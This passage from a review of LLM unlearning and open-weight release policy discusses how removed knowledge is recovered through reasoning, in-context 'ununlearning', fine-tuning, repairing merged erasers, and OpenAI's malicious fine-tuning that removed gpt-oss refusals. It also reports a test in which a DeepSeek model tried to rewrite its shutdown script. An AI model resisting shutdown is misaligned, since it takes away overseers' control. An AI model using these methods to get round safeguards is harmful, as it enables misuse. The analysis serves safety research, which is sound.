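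None of the four unlearning methods removed at least 80% of a minimal set while keeping at least 80% of the other facts. Gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B came closest, keeping 77% of the other facts. The 80% threshold is lenient, because the target is still deducible if a model loses only part of a minimal set and nothing else.

Real inferences are often less certain than these rules. For instance, Wyatt could be Camila's stepson. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines how strongly the remaining facts support the target fact. A model that has unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano may still retain the facts that the mountain has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. The paper finds that even related facts the model holds with low confidence can substantially undermine unlearning.

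The newest method tries to remove as few supporting facts as possible. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) search a model for chains of facts that lead to the target. They weight each fact by the model's confidence in it, then find the minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain.

Suppose the fact to remove is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. The model is 90% confident that Arthur is Ron's father and that Molly is his mother, but only 70% confident that Arthur is Ginny's father and 60% confident that Molly is her mother. The sibling relationship can be deduced through either parent, so hiding it also requires removing one fact about Arthur and one about Molly. Removing the two facts about Ginny's parents changes the model least, because it is less confident in them than in the facts about Ron's.

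The team unlearned 100 Harry Potter facts in this way. The table gives the results for gradient ascent as percentages. The first score column measures how much unlearning weakened the supporting chains, taking each chain's strength to be that of its weakest fact. "Nearby answers" is how often the answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same.

| Model | Facts unlearned | Chains weakened | Nearby answers | Reasoning test |
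|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 79.9 | 88.5 | 89.4 |
| | Targets and all supporting facts | 96.3 | 70.7 | 87.4 |
| | Targets and minimum cut | 92.6 | 74.5 | 88.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 55.2 | 88.8 | 74.0 |
| | Targets and all supporting facts | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Targets and minimum cut | 69.0 | 90.5 | 69.8 |

Wang and colleagues describe unlearning only the targets as an illusion of forgetting. The description fits Gemma better than Qwen, where unlearning the targets already caused most of the damage to the chains. When the researchers trained small adapters on Qwen instead of all its weights, unlearning only the targets weakened the chains by 10.9%. The minimum cut raised this to 78.9%, but the reasoning score fell from 90.0% to 62.2%.

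The method also became less effective with more targets. On Qwen, the chains weakened by an average of 99% across five unlearning methods with 50 targets, but by only 73% with 200. Because the scores come from direct questions, the supporting facts may be hidden instead of removed.

Dangerous abilities may depend on facts that nobody wants to remove. Barez and colleagues point out that a model could reconstruct a security exploit from basic programming concepts, so preventing this might mean removing much of what it knows about programming. They also warn that a model without knowledge of security flaws may be worse at avoiding them in the code it writes. They present no experiments to support these arguments, but the results on family relationships make them plausible.

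### Does better reasoning make removal less useful?

Wei and colleagues count a target as unlearned if a given adversary cannot infer it beyond a set level of confidence. Whether the same weights meet this definition can therefore depend on how well the adversary reasons.

Suppose removing a fact forces someone to reconstruct it in ten steps, and an error at any step ruins the result. Someone who gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed in about 11% of attempts. At 95% accuracy per step, the success rate rises to about 60%, and at 99% it rises to about 90%. Even if removing the fact gave useful protection against someone with 80% accuracy, it would give very little against someone with 99% accuracy.

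But reasoning can't recover every fact. Nobody can deduce from general history that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, or work out the result of an unpublished experiment from a textbook. Better reasoning mostly helps a model recover facts that follow from others, such as the steps of a procedure that a good biologist could plan. The virology developer would therefore get more lasting protection from removing measurements and experimental results.

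Some unlearning may also be easier in stronger models. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent and two of the other methods worked better on the two larger models. The team suggests that larger models capture the relations between facts better, which could help unlearning spread from the target to the facts that support it. However, the experiments covered only four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, which is too few to establish a trend.

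Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can also leak knowledge in that reasoning. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) argues that unlearning in these models has to cover the reasoning as well as the answer. A model might work out the hazardous part in full and then decline to give the final answer. A developer who tests only immediate answers to multiple-choice questions would miss this, along with any fact that the model can reconstruct by reasoning.

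## Closed and open models: when suppression is enough

Removing a fact from the weights may achieve little if the model can work it out or read it in a prompt. Removal may also be unnecessary while the developer keeps the weights private. Suppose the virology company serves its model only from its own machines. It then controls every forward pass (one run of the input through the layers) and can add an eraser, a monitor or a filter to each one. Knowledge left in the weights can do harm only if someone extracts it through prompts.

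### The case for leaving the knowledge in place

The attacks that recovered the most knowledge from unlearned models either cancelled directions in the activations or trained the model further. A customer who can only send text can't do either, so a company that keeps its model closed mainly has to defend against malicious prompts.

Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which takes away the influence of training data, from suppression, which makes unwanted outputs less likely. They class most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression, and they think suppression is often what people who ask for unlearning want. A 2019 ruling on the right to be forgotten is a legal precedent for accepting suppression. In it, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide search results from users in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying information.

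Suppression is also easier to adjust. If a filter misses a dangerous answer, the company can change the filter that day and search its logs for similar requests. It can also switch the filter off for vetted virologists. If the company had removed the knowledge, it would have to maintain a second model for them.

A system also needs some knowledge of a subject to block it. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter against pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman. But recognising a subject takes far less knowledge than mastering it, as Rathi and Radford showed for medicine with their filtered models. The company's need for a good detector is therefore a weaker reason to keep a model that is expert in dangerous virology.

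ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by the organisation Concordia AI in which a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. The test concerned behaviour, not knowledge, but it illustrates that such guardrails can help but are unreliable.

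Suppression protects only while the company controls the model. If someone steals the weights, or the company later publishes them, the hidden knowledge is released too.

### Putting the material back

Even after perfect removal, a user can still supply the missing material. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) call this "ununlearning" in *UnUnlearning*. It relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to do something new from a description or examples in the prompt.

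In their example, a model knows what "cat", "big" and "striped" mean, and defines a tiger as a big, striped cat. Even if the developer makes the model forget tigers completely, a user can describe a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "big" or "striped", but the model needs both to understand zebras.

In symbols, let M be the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and X̂ the forbidden material. Ununlearning succeeds if

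M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

With the right prompt, the unlearned model responds to the forbidden material much as the original did. The argument also applies to a model that never saw the material, so better unlearning would not answer it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to control content also need filters.

They accept that filters have limits too. A user can split a forbidden request into questions that each look harmless, and a malicious user may learn from a refusal which recipe is worth pursuing.

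The paper uses invented examples and contains no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues later found that filtered models could answer questions about biology papers when the prompt contained the abstract. This matters less when the user has to supply more information. A user can describe a tiger in a few words, but a working laboratory protocol may run to many pages, and the user has to find it first. Someone who already has the whole protocol gains less from the model.

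Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who has a recipe for a toxic molecule but doesn't understand parts of it. The model could still help in important ways, by explaining those parts or by supplying the one missing chemical reaction, which might look innocent on its own. Both kinds of help draw on ordinary chemistry, so removing the recipe from the weights wouldn't prevent them.

Suppression can work better than removal when the hazardous information is in the prompt. A model trained on filtered data can still use a dangerous paper it is given, but a model unlearned with RMU should be less able to, because the paper is itself hazardous text. Adding circuit breakers to O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models also made them less able to use such information.

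### Four kinds of access

How much protection each method still gives depends on what the user can do with the model. The last row of the table applies when the company runs both the model and the search tool.

| The user has | Eraser at inference | Misdirection | Durable unlearning | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text access only | Hides a label from linear readers, but leaves the facts | Blocks direct questions, though some prompts get through | Blocks direct questions, with little testing against clever prompts | Prevents recall of facts the model never learned, but not use of facts in the prompt |
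| A fine-tuning service | The same, if the company refits the eraser after training | Little, unless the company repeats the unlearning after training | Recovery through harmless training data | Recovery of missing facts through harmless training data |
| Published weights | Nothing | Misuse of the model exactly as downloaded | Cheap recovery by the attacks it was tested against | Use without finding the right text and training on it |
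| Web search | Still hides the label in retrieved text | May disrupt reading of hazardous pages | Recall, but probably not looking facts up | Recall, but not looking facts up |

The eraser helps the virology company least when users have only text access. Misdirection combined with an output filter is more useful then. Optimised prompts got the released RMU model to choose the right letter on multiple-choice questions much more often than to write out the right answer, and a filter could catch some of the answers that get through.

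A fine-tuning service lets customers upload their own data and train a private version of the model on the company's machines. The company can screen the uploads for dangerous virology, but this won't protect a model unlearned with RMU, because fine-tuning on a few harmless examples also brings the knowledge back. Bogen and colleagues say of such results that it is unclear which training data contribute to the unsafe ability, so the company wouldn't know what to screen for.

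Screening customers' uploads works much better if the removal is durable or the model never learned the material. Harmless text then restores little, so a customer who wants the model to know virology has to upload virology, which a screen can look for. This is probably the best reason for a closed developer to care about removal. It applies more to facts than to skills, which permitted data can partly restore.

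Once a company makes a model's weights public, it loses all the defences it had placed around the model. Bogen and colleagues note that system-level guardrails don't come with an open-weight model, so anyone who builds a product on it has to add their own. A hospital might do that, but someone who wants the dangerous answers won't.

Web search makes what the model remembers less important, at least for questions that depend on facts. When OpenAI trained an open model to be as dangerous as possible, most of the gains in biology came from stopping its refusals and training it to use a web browser. Browsing hardly helped with hacking. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Its usual problems were poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which browsing would not fix.

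A company that runs the search tool can block pages or check their contents before the model reads them, but someone running an open model can attach their own search tool without these checks.

### What happens to an eraser in a published model

If a developer publishes a model with a LEACE eraser as a separate step between two layers, anyone who downloads the model can delete that step.

The developer could instead merge the eraser into the weights. The LEACE formula is affine, so it has the form

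r(x) = Ax + b, where A = I − W⁻¹PW and b = W⁻¹PWμ

and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Suppose the next step in the model multiplies the activation by a matrix M and adds a vector c. With the eraser in front, the result is

M(Ax + b) + c = (MA)x + (Mb + c)

The developer can therefore store MA in place of M, and Mb + c in place of c. The output is the same as with a separate eraser, and there is no extra step to delete.

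In the earlier example with four activations, the eraser set the first coordinate to zero. Suppose a neuron in the next layer multiplies the two coordinates by 3 and 2 and adds the results. For the activation (1, 2), it gave 7 before erasure. After the merge, its weights are 0 and 2, and it gives 4. But the earlier layers still produce (1, 2), so an attacker can run the model up to that point and read the label from the first coordinate.

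The attacker can also repair the matrix by adding back the difference between M and MA, which is M W⁻¹PW. For a two-valued label, this difference is a single column multiplied by a single row. If M is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, but the column and row contain only 8,192 in total. A short run of fine-tuning could plausibly find a good approximation of the difference.

The merge is also harder to do thoroughly in a real language model. Activations bypass each layer along a shortcut as well as passing through it, so the developer has to change every later matrix that takes them as input. Models also rescale activations before most of these steps, so the developer has to fit the eraser to the rescaled activations.

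The developer would have to retrain the earlier layers to stop them from computing the concept, as REPO does for toxicity, and would then lose the eraser's exact formula and the proof that comes with it. An eraser in a published model is therefore useful mainly to users who want less bias and have no reason to remove the eraser.

### How developers test open models

Developers can't recall published weights, so some now try to find out in advance what an attacker could do with them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, using a method called malicious fine-tuning.

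They assumed a technically skilled attacker with at least a million dollars for computing, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build a similar one from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools, which reward a model for successful answers. One round of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and refusals fell to nearly zero with little loss of ability. For biology, they also trained the model with a web browser and specialist data they had collected, including the WMDP biology and chemistry questions.

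One test asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after malicious fine-tuning it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. This is the clearest example of how little refusal training protects an open model. The fine-tuned model still fell short of the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

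OpenAI compared the result with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the rest. On outside tests it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1, an open model. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the existing risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that the model hadn't reached the High level.

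This is much better than testing only the released version, but it left out an important and obvious attack, which is to train the model on the documents missing from its training data. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. Wallace and colleagues say that training on the missing documents might have raised the scores further.

To see whether halving the biology data in gpt-oss had made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose developers hadn't halved the data. After both were trained to stop refusing, they did about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues infer that halving the data brought no easy gain in safety, but also that an attacker might not gain much by putting it back. The evidence for either conclusion is weak, because the models differed in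 other ways and halving general biology data is a much milder step than removing dangerous virology.

Other developers have taken up the approach. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested its open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The tests included a fine-tuning study to draw out worst-case abilities, and outside testers examined Inkling for dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It is interested in reducing dangerous capabilities by curating the training data or intervening afterwards, but says this "remains an active research question rather than an established solution".

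Thinking Machines would therefore widen access in stages, for example by offering a monitored service, hosted fine-tuning or access for vetted defenders before publishing the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also argues for tiered release instead of a choice between open and closed.

DeepSeek's policy, which it summarized publicly on December 3, 2026, requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company tests every candidate for open release without the guardrails of its hosted service. It then assigns the model a level for each area of risk. A level 1 model is weaker than the best open model, a level 2 model matches or beats it, and a level 3 model matches or beats the frontier. DeepSeek won't publish the weights of a level 3 model unless an analysis shows a documented margin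 of safety.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can delay the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, as 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports. Removing a capability is harder than writing a policy that calls for it. The document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by December 4, according to 观察者网, so the company may no longer stand by all of it.

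Even developers that keep their best models closed see value in open ones. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says that Anthropic has never advocated banning open models. He worries that guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to open models and that nobody can withdraw the weights (full statement reprinted in Davison, 2026, *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights*). If he is right, the case for open release depends heavily on whether developers can leave the dangerous capabilities out.

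### What a higher cost buys

Developers and researchers still disagree about whether making recovery more expensive is worth the ability that a model loses. The attacker in OpenAI's study could spend at least $1 million, and retraining a filtered model costs an estimated $50, so the filter would hardly hinder them. But someone who can download a model and doesn't know how to train it may give up. The value of the safeguard depends on how many dangerous people there are of each kind, and nobody has good figures for that.

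The loss of ability varies greatly between methods, from nothing measurable for filtering to over ten points of general knowledge for TAR. Filtering out clearly hazardous text therefore seems worthwhile even if it stops only unskilled attackers, while TAR seems to remove too much ability for the protection it gives. The loss is greater for people whose work is close to the forbidden subject, such as vaccine researchers.

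Bogen and colleagues doubt that the trade can ever be very good. They warn against hoping for a model that can do "everything but X", which they compare to a computer that can run every program except the harmful ones. They note that a toaster can't design a bioweapon, but it can't do much besides make toast. The comparison is persuasive for skills, which a model can rebuild from its other abilities, but less so for isolated facts, such as an unpublished measurement, which a model can lack without becoming less general. In 2024 they also doubted that unlearning methods would improve much soon. Newer methods do resist retraining better, although they have had little testing against other attacks.

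Any protection also lasts only until someone publishes an equally capable model without the safeguard. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity (reported in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). A developer who removes a capability from one open model may therefore delay its spread only briefly, unless other developers do the same.

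This is why OpenAI and Thinking Machines both ask how much a release would add to the risk from existing open models. This comparison is sensible for a single release but can mislead over a series of them. If each new model is allowed to score 3 points higher on a dangerous task than the best open model before it, ten releases can add 30 points even though each step looks small. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering the absolute risk as well. DeepSeek's levels have a similar weakness, because a model can drop from level 3 to level 2 when closed models improve, even though it is no less dangerous.

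A short delay can still help if people use it to prepare. Thinking Machines Lab cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. If open models matched this ability four to seven months later, defenders would have had until sometime between August and November to fix such flaws. Preparing vaccines and treatments for a new virus usually takes longer than patching software, so the same delay would probably improve safety less in biology.
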